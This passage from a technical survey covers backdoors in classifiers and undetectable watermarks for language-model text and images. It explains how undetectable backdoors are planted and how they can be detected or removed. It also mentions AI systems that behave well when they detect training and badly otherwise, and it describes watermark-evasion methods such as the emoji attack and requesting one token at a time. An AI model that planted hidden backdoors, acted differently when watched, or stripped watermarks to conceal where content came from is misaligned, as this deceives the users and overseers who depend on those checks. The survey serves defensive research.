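2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f* from F that disagrees with f on x* but on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the classifier's full description and must say which pair it is.

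The attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Otherwise, if F contains the classifiers that output 1 on exactly one input, the attacker could let f output 1 only on x* and f* output 1 only on some other random input. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a random classifier of this type and an unrelated random input, and could do no better than guess. In effect, the attacker would have removed a backdoor from f instead of adding one to f*.

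A defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability

1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε)

or by guessing if that is below ½. The symbol Θ hides a constant factor. VC(F), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in F can label in every possible way. Straight lines in the plane, for example, can separate some sets of three points in all eight ways but can never do this for four points, so their VC dimension is 3. The same quantity determines how many examples a learner needs.

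The defender relearns the function from small samples. Suppose the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoored classifier f* differs from the original f on one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 inputs, labels them with the suspicious classifier, and trains a learner on them to predict the label of the suspicious input. Such a sample has less than a 20% chance of containing any input on which f and f* disagree, so the learner usually predicts f's output. The defender repeats this many times and reports a backdoor if most predictions differ from the classifier's output on the suspicious input. Christiano and colleagues' proof gives a success rate of about 98.5% for these numbers.

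If ε is as large as 1/VC(F), the strategy can fail completely. The attacker can let D be uniform over a set of inputs for which F contains every possible labelling, and flip only the label of x*. The defender then cannot infer the correct label of x* from the other labels.

The learner in the general proof takes exponential time, but if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it and the whole defence becomes efficient. A decision tree classifies an input by checking one bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, and for uniformly random inputs the defender has a faster method, which is to check only how deep that leaf is. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, about 0.1%. Now suppose f and f* disagree on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If x* reaches leaves at depths a and b in the two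 trees, fixing at most a + b bits makes an input reach both. The trees therefore disagree on at least a fraction 2^(−a−b) of all inputs, so a + b must be at least 40. Because x* is random, a is almost certainly below 20, so b must be above 20.

For general circuits, no efficient defence is possible if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker's f is an obfuscated pseudorandom function, which gives each input a bit that looks random to anyone without its key. For the backdoored f*, the attacker uses a "punctured" key, which computes the function everywhere except at the trigger x*, and separately stores the wrong answer for x* in the program. A program that stored the correct answer would behave exactly like f, so its obfuscated version would be indistinguishable from f. Changing the stored answer to the wrong one is also undetectable, because nobody with only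 the punctured key can tell which bit is correct. The defender therefore cannot efficiently distinguish f with a random input from f* with its trigger.

The obstacle is purely computational. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because circuits of polynomial size have polynomial VC dimension and f* here differs from f on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether efficient defence is possible for circuits of logarithmic depth.

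The positive results are compatible with the undetectability results of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, whose auditor has a model but no suspicious input. With the signature backdoor, for example, an auditor who finds the signature check in the weights can run it on an incoming loan application and see whether it accepts. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also let the key holder alter any input, whereas triggers in the game come from the ordinary distribution D. The positive theorems therefore do not automatically cover an altered loan application, which may be unlike any input from D.

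The random trigger also matters because Christiano and colleagues are interested in AI systems that might behave well whenever they detect signs of training and badly otherwise. The "trigger" in such a system would come from the architecture and training data, not from a random draw. They find learning-based defences unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the problem. They have more hope for methods that examine how a model computes its answer, as the leaf-depth test does.

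### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) treat every backdoor as the attacker's choice of a function that misbehaves on inputs of interest, from among the many that would pass the bank's accuracy test. Their defender queries the delivered model and produces new answers whose distribution is almost the same whichever accurate model the attacker chose, so the backdoor has almost no influence on those answers.

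The defender does not need to trust the model, because it can check the model's accuracy with about 1/ε² labelled examples, where ε is the error rate the model must not exceed. The procedure does assume that the true function the model is meant to approximate has a suitable mathematical structure. It must also use fewer resources than training a new model, since otherwise the defender could discard the delivered model and train its own.

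#### Cleaning a whole model

Global removal produces a complete clean model. It applies to inputs made of n entries, each +1 or −1, with all combinations equally likely. Any function of such inputs is a sum of products of entries, each multiplied by a number called a Fourier coefficient. For example, the majority of three entries is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

Suppose the correct loan decision is the majority of three out of 1,000 yes-or-no entries, but the bank does not know which three. A backdoored model that is wrong on 0.1% of inputs can differ from the true function by at most 0.002 in any Fourier coefficient. The true function's four coefficients of ±½ therefore remain large in the model, and all the others stay tiny, wherever the attacker put the errors. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm efficiently finds the large coefficients by querying the model. The defender then estimates their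 values from trusted examples and builds a new classifier from them, so nothing specific to the attacker's model remains.

The general theorem requires the true function to be close to one whose non-zero coefficients all have absolute value at least τ. For classifiers, it also requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)². Decision trees of depth log₂ n satisfy the first condition with τ = 2/n. The best-known general method for learning these trees from random examples takes about n^(log n) steps, while removal takes polynomial time. But when n = 1,024, the delivered model must be wrong on at most about 3 in 100 million inputs, which few real classifiers achieve.

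#### Correcting one answer at a time

Local removal cleans only the model's answer for the current input, which can take much less computation than cleaning the whole model. It uses random self-correction, a technique from the 1980s that replaces one query with several random ones.

Suppose the true function is f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ + 5x₂ modulo 101. The defender knows that f is linear with no constant term, but does not know its coefficients. The delivered model is right on 98% of inputs, and the attacker has made it return 77 for the input (10, 20), where the correct answer is 29. The defender draws a random pair, say (64, 7), and subtracts it from (10, 20) to get (47, 13) modulo 101. The model returns 25 for (64, 7) and 4 for (47, 13). Because f is linear, these add up to the correct answer, 25 + 4 = 29.

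Each of the two queries is uniformly random on its own, even though their sum is fixed. Each therefore has a 2% chance of hitting a wrong answer, so the sum of the two answers is wrong at most 4% of the time. If the defender repeats this 11 times and takes the most common result, the chance of error is below 2 in a million. This holds for every input, including the one the attacker cares about most. With only two coefficients, the defender could easily learn f directly, but with a million coefficients that would take at least a million examples, while each correction attempt would still need only two queries.

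Real-valued inputs are more difficult because, if they lie in a bounded region, subtracting a random point from x* may give a point outside it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues instead choose two random points on a line through x* and extrapolate along the line. Each point must individually be uniform over the whole region, which picking points uniformly along the line would not achieve. In a 100-dimensional ball, points within half the radius of the centre make up only 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume, but picking uniformly along a line from the centre to the surface would select them half the time. The correct method therefore favours points far from the centre.

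Extrapolation magnifies errors, so to answer within δ of the ideal value on n-dimensional inputs, the defender needs a model accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. With 1,000 dimensions and δ = 1, that means accuracy to within 0.00005. An attacker can still control where the answer falls within the margin δ, and so could change the decision for applicants close to an approval threshold. If the noise in the true labels is benign, a refined version of the defense that also uses some trusted examples removes any systematic bias and reduces the magnification from about n to about n^0.9.

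The same idea works for polynomials. A polynomial of degree d in n variables can have around nᵈ coefficients, but along a line it is a polynomial in one variable, which d + 1 points determine. In Alam and Saalmann's version for modular arithmetic, if the model is wrong on at most a fraction 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs, it answers all d + 1 queries correctly with probability at least 2/3. Over the real numbers, the magnification grows to about (nd²)ᵈ.

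#### Why structure is necessary

A defender has to assume something about the true function. If its labels are completely random, an answer on one input reveals nothing about another, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that querying the model is no better than collecting labelled examples. Queries can help much more when the function has structure. In learning parity with noise, for example, the Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find the secret parity rule by querying a mostly correct model.

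There is no proof that the true labels for loan decisions or photographs are linear or have large Fourier coefficients. Alam and Saalmann leave open what structure backdoor removal requires in general, and whether natural language is randomly self-reducible in any meaningful way. The theorems so far show that undetectable backdoors can sometimes be removed, but they don't provide a way to remove them from a language model.

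### Smoothing the input

Randomised smoothing makes a weaker assumption, that the correct answer seldom changes when the input changes slightly. The defender adds random noise to several copies of an input and combines the model's answers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues analyse this for a model h with outputs between −1 and +1. If the noise in each coordinate is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the averaged model h̄ satisfies

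|h̄(x) − h̄(y)| ≤ 3.85 · distance(x, y) / σ

for every h, however malicious. More noise therefore gives stronger protection. But it also adds up to 2Lσ√d to the average error, where d is the number of coordinates and L bounds how steeply the true function changes. This second bound also assumes that inputs are uniform over some region, although the bank can simply test how accurate h̄ is.

The constants make the guarantee weak. In the paper's example, L is at most d^(−3/4), h has an average error of ε, and σ is ε·d^(1/4). Smoothing then at most triples the error, and changing the output by more than ¼ requires moving the input by more than about ε·d^(1/4)/15. For inputs of 0s and 1s and ε = 0.1, the guarantee covers a single flipped bit only when the input has more than half a billion bits. A particular model may perform much better when tested.

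For classifiers, the defender takes a majority vote instead of an average. Alam and Saalmann give a theorem by Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter that if the winning answer has probability p under the noise, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. It is 2.33 for p = 0.99 and 0 for p = ½.

Hiding a 512-bit signature in the lowest bits of a small greyscale image typically changes 256 pixels by one brightness step each, a distance of √256 = 16. With σ = 10 steps and p = 0.99, the radius R is 23, so smoothing neutralises the change. The noise also scrambles the signature, so the backdoor no longer activates. However, an attacker who expects noise can protect the signature with an error-correcting code, though this requires a larger change to the input. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore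 stress that smoothing is reliable only if the defender knows a bound on the size of the change and the attacker cannot exceed it. An attacker might also force the defender to add so much noise that the classifier becomes useless on ordinary inputs.

Noise strong enough to mask the key of the random-feature backdoor would also ruin the classifier's outputs, because much smaller random perturbations already do.

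Smoothing also does not protect against backdoors that need no change to the input. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe a tax-screening model with a secret whitelist of people whose returns it never flags. Whoever trains the model can corrupt its answers for the whole neighbourhood of each whitelisted return without noticeably lowering overall accuracy, so every noisy copy of the return gets the same wrong answer. Random self-correction avoids this problem by spreading its queries over the whole distribution. To corrupt the answers to those queries, the attacker would have to make the model noticeably inaccurate.

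### Verifying how the model was trained

A bank can also try to prevent the backdoor by requiring a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. In *zkDL* (2023), the trainer commits to the data, labels and initial weights, then proves, without revealing the data or the model, that each training step was correct. The commitment fixes the initial weights but does not by itself prove that the trainer drew them honestly, so the random-feature backdoor is still possible.

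If neither the bank nor the trainer can be trusted with the random numbers, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that several servers generate them together. Each server commits to a random string before seeing the others', and then all the servers reveal their strings and combine them bit by bit, writing 1 where the number of 1s is odd and 0 elsewhere, so 0110 and 1011 give 1101. If even one server chose its string honestly, the result is random. A dishonest server could still block an unfavorable outcome by refusing to reveal its string, so the protocol needs a rule for that case.

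*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) derives a seed from the training dataset. A public pseudorandom generator expands the seed into the initial weights and the order of the data, and the verifier can recompute both. The paper rejects the simpler option of testing whether the initial weights look random, because such tests are loose enough for an adversary to exploit. For example, the weights of the hidden-direction backdoor pass every efficient test.

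Proving that training was honest takes considerably more work than the training itself, and Alam and Saalmann note that the size of modern models makes verification difficult in practice. The approach also assumes that the bank knows which algorithm it wants. If the bank is paying for the company's expertise as well as its computers, there may be no agreed algorithm to verify. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues leave that case open.

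Verified training cannot stop a company from poisoning data it supplies, because the proof shows only that the company trained correctly on those data. Under Kaneko's theorem, a defender with enough labelled triggers can reconstruct the backdoor's rule if the company can insert the backdoor only by poisoning labels. Neither guarantee covers training inputs optimised against a secret key.

| Task | Assumption | Result |
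|---|---|---|
| Detect a trigger patch | The auditor has all the weights of a ReLU network | Σ₂ᵖ-complete in the worst case (*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*) |
| Reconstruct the trigger rule | The rule entered only through labels, and the defender has as many labelled examples as the attacker | The defender can learn the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it (Kaneko) |
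| Recognise a triggering input, with unlimited time | The trigger is random, and ε is far below 1/VC(F) | Almost always possible (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Recognise a triggering input, in polynomial time | The trigger is random, ε is small enough, and the class is efficiently learnable | Possible (Christiano and colleagues) |
| Recognise a triggering input, in polynomial time | General circuits, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | No better than guessing, up to a negligible amount (Christiano and colleagues) |
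| Remove backdoors from a whole model | Uniform inputs, a true function close to one with only large Fourier coefficients, and a very accurate model | A clean model, almost independent of the attacker's choices (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) |
| Remove a backdoor's effect on one answer | Uniform inputs from a convex region, and a true function close to linear or polynomial | An answer within a stated margin of the ideal one (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues) |
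| Neutralise small input changes by smoothing | A known bound on the change, and a smooth true function | Nearby inputs get similar answers, with some loss of accuracy (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) |
| Prevent tampering during training | An agreed algorithm, trusted data and honest random numbers | The trainer cannot plant a backdoor through the weights or randomness (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues) |

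## Proofs that model outputs can carry undetectable watermarks

A provider who watermarks a chatbot wants the same guarantee as an attacker who plants a backdoor, which is that no efficient test should distinguish the altered system from the ordinary one without the secret key. The provider can replace the model's random draws with numbers that only look random, and someone with the key can later check whether a text follows those numbers.

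### What the scheme must guarantee

Christ and colleagues' scheme has three algorithms, called Setup, Wat and Detect. Setup generates the detection key sk, and Wat answers prompts in the model's place.

The scheme is undetectable if, for every polynomial-time distinguisher D,

| Pr[D outputs 1 when querying Model] − Pr[D outputs 1 when querying Wat] | ≤ negl(λ)

For comparison, D also has the original model, including the probability of every next token. It lacks only the key.

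The scheme is sound if, for every text x of reasonable length,

Pr[Detect(sk, x) = true] ≤ negl(λ)

where the probability is over the choice of key. Because the text is fixed and the key is random, soundness requires no assumption about how people write.

Detection is guaranteed only for responses that involved enough random choice. Christ and colleagues measure how much chance went into a particular response x by its empirical entropy:

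Hₑ(x) = −log₂ Pr[Model answers the prompt with x]

A response of 200 words, each with probability ½, has 200 bits of empirical entropy. A one-word answer with probability 0.99 has about 0.014 bits. The scheme is complete if Detect almost never misses a response whose empirical entropy exceeds a stated bound, which may depend on the response's length.

Robustness extends completeness to altered text. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes the alteration as a channel, a random process that might, for example, replace each token with probability 10%. The detector must still succeed when it receives only a stretch of the response, altered by the channel. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it specifies the channel.

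### Marking one response

The mathematics is simplest when every token is a single bit, and any model can work this way. GPT-4's vocabulary has 100,277 tokens, for example, so 17 bits are enough to number them, and the embedder can generate each token's bits one at a time with the right probabilities.

Suppose the provider and the detector share a secret list of random numbers u₁, u₂, …, each uniform between 0 and 1. When the model gives probability p to the next bit being 1, the provider outputs 1 if the next secret number is at most p, and 0 otherwise. A uniform number is at most p with probability p, so the response has exactly the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

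The detector gives each bit a score, ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0. Here are five bits of a watermarked response:

| Model's probability of a 1 | Secret number | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 1 | 1.17 |
| 0.7 | 0.82 | 0 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 1 | 2.21 |
| 1.0 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.45 |

The scores add up to 6.34. In a text written without the key, each bit scores 1 on average, so five bits would average 5. In watermarked text, a bit that was equally likely to be 0 or 1 averages 1.69, and a bit with p = 0.9 averages 1.33. A bit that had to be 1 whatever the secret number was, like the fifth, still averages only 1. The detector doesn't need the prompt because it never uses p.

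Five bits are too few to detect the watermark, because the scores fluctuate. Christ and colleagues show that the total score of a watermarked response behaves like that of an unrelated text plus about 0.69 per bit of empirical entropy. For a response of L bits, the random part of the score has a standard deviation of √L. If a 10,000-bit response has 1,000 bits of empirical entropy, the watermark raises its score by about 693, or seven standard deviations. With only 100 bits of empirical entropy, the gain is 69, which is too small to distinguish from random variation. The entropy needed for detection therefore grows with the square root of the length.

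### Two identical answers

The list of secret numbers keeps the watermark undetectable for only one response. Suppose a user asks twice for 20 tosses of a fair coin. The first answer is perfectly random, but if the embedder starts again from the top of the list, the second answer is identical to the first. An unmarked model would repeat its first answer only about once in a million tries.

Each answer on its own has exactly the same distribution as an answer from the unwatermarked model, a property known as distortion-freeness, but undetectability also requires that multiple answers, taken together, look like that model's output. The difference also matters to users who don't care about watermarks, because favouring the same opening words in every response makes a chatbot worse.

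Keeping several lists and picking one at random for each response only postpones the problem. Christ and Gunn point out that the detector must then compare a text with every list. With a million lists, the detector's work grows a millionfold, but a user will probably still see a repeat after about 1,200 responses. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) identify the same two weaknesses, limited diversity and slow detection, in an earlier distortion-free scheme. Their practical scheme improves on both, but they prove undetectability for a separate, theoretical construction.

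### Taking the seed from the text

Christ and colleagues generate fresh numbers for every response with a pseudorandom function F, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key sk. If each response has its own label r, the embedder can compute the j-th number as F(sk, r, j), but the detector then needs to know r. If r were a counter, the provider would have to keep all its servers synchronised, and the detector would have to try every value used so far. Writing r into the text would leave a visible mark.

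Their solution is to let the beginning of the response serve as the label:

1. The embedder draws the first bits with true randomness, exactly as the unmarked model would, and keeps a running total of their empirical entropy.
2. When the total reaches λ, everything written so far becomes r.
3. From then on, the embedder outputs 1 when F(sk, r, j) is at most p, and 0 otherwise.

The detector tries every prefix of the text as r. It returns true if, for any prefix, the remaining n bits score more than n + λ√n.

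The proof of undetectability depends on labels never repeating. An opening with at least λ bits of empirical entropy has probability at most 2^(−λ), so a new response is very unlikely to reuse an earlier label. With λ = 128, the chance that any two of a trillion responses share a label is below 2 in 10¹⁵. If no label repeats, the embedder never evaluates F twice at the same point. Replacing F's outputs with truly random numbers would then give exactly the original model's distribution, so any test that could detect the watermark could also distinguish F from a random function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, so the scheme only needs to assume that one-way functions exist.

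The embedder counts the entropy in each response, not the amount the model usually produces. If a hostile user asks for text with only one possible wording, the total never reaches λ and the embedder changes nothing. Older steganographic methods usually treat the source as a black box that supplies samples, so they cannot measure when enough randomness has accumulated and have to assume that it has.

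Christ and colleagues prove soundness by showing that a fixed text passes the threshold for any given candidate label with probability at most (4/5)^λ. With λ = 128 and 1,000 candidate labels, the probability that the text passes for at least one label is at most about 4 in 10 billion. The bound is loose, so the true probability is far smaller.

A second version of the scheme handles cropped text. It divides the response into blocks that each contain enough entropy and uses each block as the label for the next one. The detector needs only two consecutive intact blocks.

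### Why predictable text stays unmarked

Any sound watermarking scheme, including this one, needs an entropy requirement to be undetectable. Christ and colleagues prove that if a sound scheme regularly marks responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy, someone can detect the watermark with a number of queries that grows exponentially in t.

To see why, suppose a prompt asks for ten words, each "heads" or "tails". There are 1,024 possible answers, each with 10 bits of empirical entropy. Soundness means that a detector with a random key accepts hardly any of them. To make most responses detectable, the embedder must produce the few accepted answers much more often than the rest. Without a watermark, a user who sends the prompt a million times should see each answer about 977 times, so they will notice if a handful dominate. At 128 bits of entropy, there are too many possible answers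 for a user to compare their frequencies this way.

Requiring high entropy only on average would not be enough. A model could return an empty answer 99% of the time and a very long random string otherwise. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but 99% of its responses cannot carry a watermark.

### Error-correcting codes that look random

The label makes the scheme fragile. If an editor changes one word in the opening, the detector computes a different label and different numbers for everything that follows. In the "emoji attack", a user asks the model to put an emoji after every word and then deletes the emojis, which breaks up every contiguous stretch that the detector needs.

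Christ and Gunn replace the label with a pseudorandom code. It has three algorithms, for generating keys, encoding and decoding, and it must meet three conditions:

- The decoder recovers the message from a codeword even after a stated channel has corrupted it.
- The decoder rejects any fixed string chosen independently of the key, except with negligible probability.
- Without the decoding key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish any number of codewords from fresh random strings.

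For a basic watermark, a "zero-bit" code is enough. Its only message is that a watermark is present.

The first and third conditions are hard to satisfy together, because error correction requires redundancy and redundancy is a pattern. For example, a simple code draws ℓ random bits, then computes each further bit by applying a pseudorandom function to the ℓ bits before it. The detector checks how many bits obey this rule. One wrong bit affects ℓ + 1 checks, so the code tolerates only error rates well below 1/ℓ. With ℓ = 128, that is well under 1%. With ℓ = 10, the code tolerates more errors, but the same ten bits will probably appear twice within a few dozen codewords, and the bit that follows them will be the same both times. Earlier hash-based watermarks face the same trade-off.

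### Parity checks on eight bits

Christ and Gunn's code is built on parity checks. Each check names a few positions and requires an even number of 1s there. For example, the word 1011 1100 satisfies these four checks:

- Positions 1, 2 and 5 contain 1, 0 and 1.
- Positions 2, 3 and 6 contain 0, 1 and 1.
- Positions 3, 4 and 7 contain 1, 1 and 0.
- Positions 1, 4 and 8 contain 1, 1 and 0.

A check fails only when it contains an odd number of errors. If an error flips the third bit, the second and third checks fail and the other two hold. If another error also flips the second bit, the first check fails, but the second holds again because it now contains two errors.

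If errors flip each bit independently with probability p, a check on t positions holds with probability

½ + ½(1 − 2p)ᵗ

A check that covers three positions holds with probability ½ + ½ · 0.8³ = 75.6% at a 10% error rate and ½ + ½ · 0.4³ = 53.2% at a 30% error rate. In a string unrelated to the key, each check holds with probability 50%.

The detector counts how many checks hold. With r checks, Christ and Gunn set the threshold at a fraction ½ + r^(−1/4), which is 6,000 for 10,000 checks. An unrelated string satisfies about 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so a false alarm would require a count 20 standard deviations above average. A codeword with 10% errors satisfies about 7,560 checks and passes, but one with 30% errors satisfies about 5,320 and fails. That count is still six standard deviations above chance, so a lower threshold would catch it but cause more false alarms. Catching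 it with the original formula would require a key with almost a million checks.

### Hiding the checks

The key holder first picks r random checks on n positions. Then they construct a random matrix G of 0s and 1s whose columns all satisfy every check. To make a codeword, the encoder computes

c = Gu ⊕ z ⊕ e

Here ⊕ is addition modulo 2, u is a fresh random string, z is a fixed random string in the key, and e is noise that flips each bit with a small probability. Gu is a sum of columns of G, so it satisfies every check. The detector adds z to the string it receives to cancel the z in the codeword, then counts how many checks the result satisfies.

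The code needs both z and the noise. Without z, the all-zero string would satisfy every check under every key, which would violate soundness. The noise prevents anyone with enough codewords from finding the hidden equations by Gaussian elimination. It makes distinguishing codewords from random strings the problem of learning parity with noise (LPN), described earlier, which is believed to be hard even for someone who knows G. The encoder can therefore be public, and only the checks, which make decoding possible, have to stay secret.

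The number of positions per check decides how well the code balances its two goals. The last column below gives the number of possible checks for a codeword of 20,000 bits, which someone without the key could search one by one:

| Positions per check | Checks that hold at 10% errors | Checks that hold at 30% errors | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75.6% | 53.2% | 1.3 × 10¹² |
| 10 | 55.4% | 50.005% | 2.8 × 10³⁶ |

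Christ and Gunn let the number of positions grow in proportion to log n. This is small enough to tolerate any constant error rate below one half and large enough that a search takes about n^(log n) steps. That number grows faster than any polynomial, but only slightly, and the margin is small at practical sizes.

The proof must also show that G looks random even though its columns satisfy hidden checks, which Christ and Gunn do in one of two ways. They can make G so narrow that it is statistically almost random, but then u is short, and LPN must be hard even for attackers who take around 2^√n steps. Or they can keep G wider and rely on the planted XOR assumption, which says that detecting a planted sparse check is hard. An anonymous reviewer found that an earlier version of their paper had used this second assumption with parameters for which it is false. Their proof of robustness had also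 overlooked that errors in one part of a response could depend on codewords in another. Both repairs left the main results intact, but they show how much such a guarantee depends on exact parameters.

Pseudorandom codes also need more specific assumptions than the first watermark. *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) reports two proofs that nobody can build such codes from general-purpose tools like public-key encryption used as black boxes.

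### How a codeword steers the text

Let x be the next bit of the codeword and p the model's probability that the next bit of text is 1. If p is at most ½, the embedder outputs 1 with probability 2p when x = 1 and always outputs 0 when x = 0. If p is above ½, it always outputs 1 when x = 1 and outputs 0 with probability 2(1 − p) when x = 0.

For p = 0.4, the embedder outputs 1 with probability 0.8 when the codeword bit x is 1 and with probability 0 when x is 0. Since x looks like a fair coin toss, the average probability is 0.4, which equals p. The text bit matches x 80% of the time when x = 1 and always when x = 0, or 90% of the time overall. In general, the rate of agreement is ½ plus the smaller of p and 1 − p.

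Christ and Gunn treat these mismatches as errors in a channel, so the text is a noisy copy of the codeword. If every bit has p = 0.4, the error rate is 10%, ignoring the encoder's own noise, and 75.6% of three-position checks hold. If someone then flips a random quarter of the bits, the error rate rises to 0.1 · 0.75 + 0.9 · 0.25 = 30%, and 53.2% of the checks hold. The detector can still recognise the text if it has enough checks. The theorem guarantees detection for any constant rate of random substitutions below one half, provided the response has enough entropy.

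Deletions shift every later bit to a new position, so handling them requires another layer. Christ and Gunn replace each codeword bit with a block of random bits whose majority equals it, so a 1 might become 01101. A random block of 10,001 bits typically contains about 100 more of one value than the other, so losing bits at random leaves most majorities unchanged. The detector cuts the text into equal pieces, takes the majority of each, and decodes the result with the original code. This gives an undetectable watermark that can resist emojis inserted at random places. However, the proof assumes that mismatches between text and codeword are independent random errors, which *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* calls unrealistic for most natural language.

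### Signs in a diffusion model's noise

The same codes can mark images. A latent diffusion model starts from a long list of numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution. It removes noise from them step by step, guided by the prompt, and decodes the result into pixels. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (Gunn, Zhao and Song, 2024) puts the codeword into the starting numbers.

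A Gaussian distribution centered on zero is symmetric, so a number drawn from it is equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever its size. The embedder draws new sizes for each image and takes the signs from a codeword. For example, if the sizes are 0.8, 1.3, 0.2 and 0.5 and the codeword gives +, −, −, +, the model starts from 0.8, −1.3, −0.2 and 0.5. *Reject and Report* (2026) explains that truly random signs would make the starting noise exactly Gaussian, so the codeword's pseudorandom signs make it computationally indistinguishable from Gaussian noise. The rest of the process is unchanged, so the finished images are also computationally indistinguishable from unwatermarked ones.

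Detection is harder for images than for text, where the detector reads the noisy codeword directly. The starting noise isn't visible in an image, so the detector has to estimate it. Gunn, Zhao and Song's detector converts the pixels back into the model's internal representation, then runs the diffusion process in reverse without the prompt. It passes the signs of the estimated numbers to the decoder. An estimate close to zero is weak evidence of the true sign, so the decoder takes account of how certain each sign is.

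Detection can tolerate a poor estimate of the noise. If each recovered number had an independent Gaussian error as large as the noise itself, a quarter of the signs would be wrong, which a suitable code can correct. But no theorem establishes how accurately the reverse process recovers the noise, especially after someone compresses or edits the image. Detection therefore depends on how the neural networks behave as well as on the code, whereas undetectability follows from the code alone.

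### Text with one bit of entropy per word

According to Christ, Golowich and colleagues, realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word. This is a problem for a code that works on the 17-bit version of each token. Suppose the model always has two equally likely next tokens. The first bit in which they differ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the embedder can match it to the codeword. The other 16 bits are forced, and each agrees with the codeword half the time, so the text agrees in 9 of 17 positions on average, or 52.9%. A three-position check then holds with probability 50.01%, which is too close to chance to be of much use.

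The embedder in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* draws two candidate tokens and prefers the one whose random label matches the secret bit. It does better because it uses only one codeword bit per token. If there are two possible tokens, their labels differ half the time, and the chosen token then matches the secret bit in three cases out of four. The overall agreement is 62.5%, and a three-position check holds with probability 50.8%. The paper proves that the watermark survives random substitution of any constant fraction of tokens below one half, as long as a constant fraction of the tokens in a long enough stretch have one bit of entropy each. This requirement does not grow with vocabulary size.

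At one bit of entropy per token, no scheme can withstand an adversary who chooses which half of the tokens to change. Suppose a response consists of 2L tokens, each "Zero" or "One" with equal probability. By changing at most L of them, an adversary can reach at least half of all possible sequences. If the detector accepted all of those, it would accept a random sequence at least half the time, violating soundness. So some change to at most half the tokens must remove the watermark.

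### Insertions and deletions

Random deletions are a weak model of editing because people choose which words to add or remove. Sparse parity checks work poorly against such chosen edits. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* that a single insertion can corrupt a check even when it falls outside the positions the check reads, because it shifts the bits in those positions.

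Golowich and Moitra (2024) constructed the first undetectable watermark that survives a constant fraction of insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary. Their code uses a large alphabet instead of bits, so it needs much more entropy per token than ordinary prose has.

Christ, Golowich and colleagues removed the need for a large alphabet in December 2025. They start from a well-known error-correcting code, secretly shuffle its positions and relabel the symbols at each one, then add noise. The key holder undoes the shuffling and relabelling and decodes as usual. Their binary code tolerates a constant fraction of worst-case edits and has no known attack comparable to the n^(log n) search that works against all earlier pseudorandom codes. It also works at constant entropy per token, but the guaranteed tolerance is tiny. The tolerance shrinks roughly with the seventh power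 of the entropy, so halving the entropy divides the tolerated fraction of edits by about 128.

The security of this code depends on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. Christ, Golowich and colleagues show that the conjecture follows from an assumption used elsewhere in cryptography, and that it withstands a broad class of simple attacks. They also show that shuffling, relabelling and noise are all necessary, since for some codes an efficient test succeeds if any one of them is missing. These results are reasonable evidence for a new conjecture, but LPN has withstood far more scrutiny.

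Huang and colleagues keep Christ and Gunn's original assumptions, but their code tolerates fewer edits. They use a randomised mapping that turns k edits into about k² substitutions, which a parity-check code can correct. For a codeword of n bits, the number of edits can be n^c for any fixed c below 1. With c = 1/2, a codeword of a million bits could tolerate about 1,000 edits, ignoring constants. The tolerated fraction falls towards zero as codewords get longer. Unlike the code based on shuffling, theirs allows public encoding.

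### No watermark survives every attack

Christ and colleagues prove that any undetectable watermark can be evaded if users can supply the beginning of a response and ask for the next token. A single token has only about 100,000 possible values, so a tester could tally repeated samples and notice a change in their frequencies. To remain undetectable, the watermarked model must therefore choose that token almost exactly as the original model would. A user who requests one token at a time can then build a long unmarked text, using one query per token.

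Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, prove a more general result that also covers watermarks not claimed to be undetectable. They call a watermark strong if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the content noticeably worse. The attacker does not have to preserve the text's meaning. For example, a student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade.

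Let Q(x, y) be the quality of response y to prompt x, on a scale from 0 to 1. The attacker has two tools:

- A quality oracle computes Q for any response.
- A perturbation oracle makes a small random change to a response, and has at least some fixed chance of not lowering its quality.

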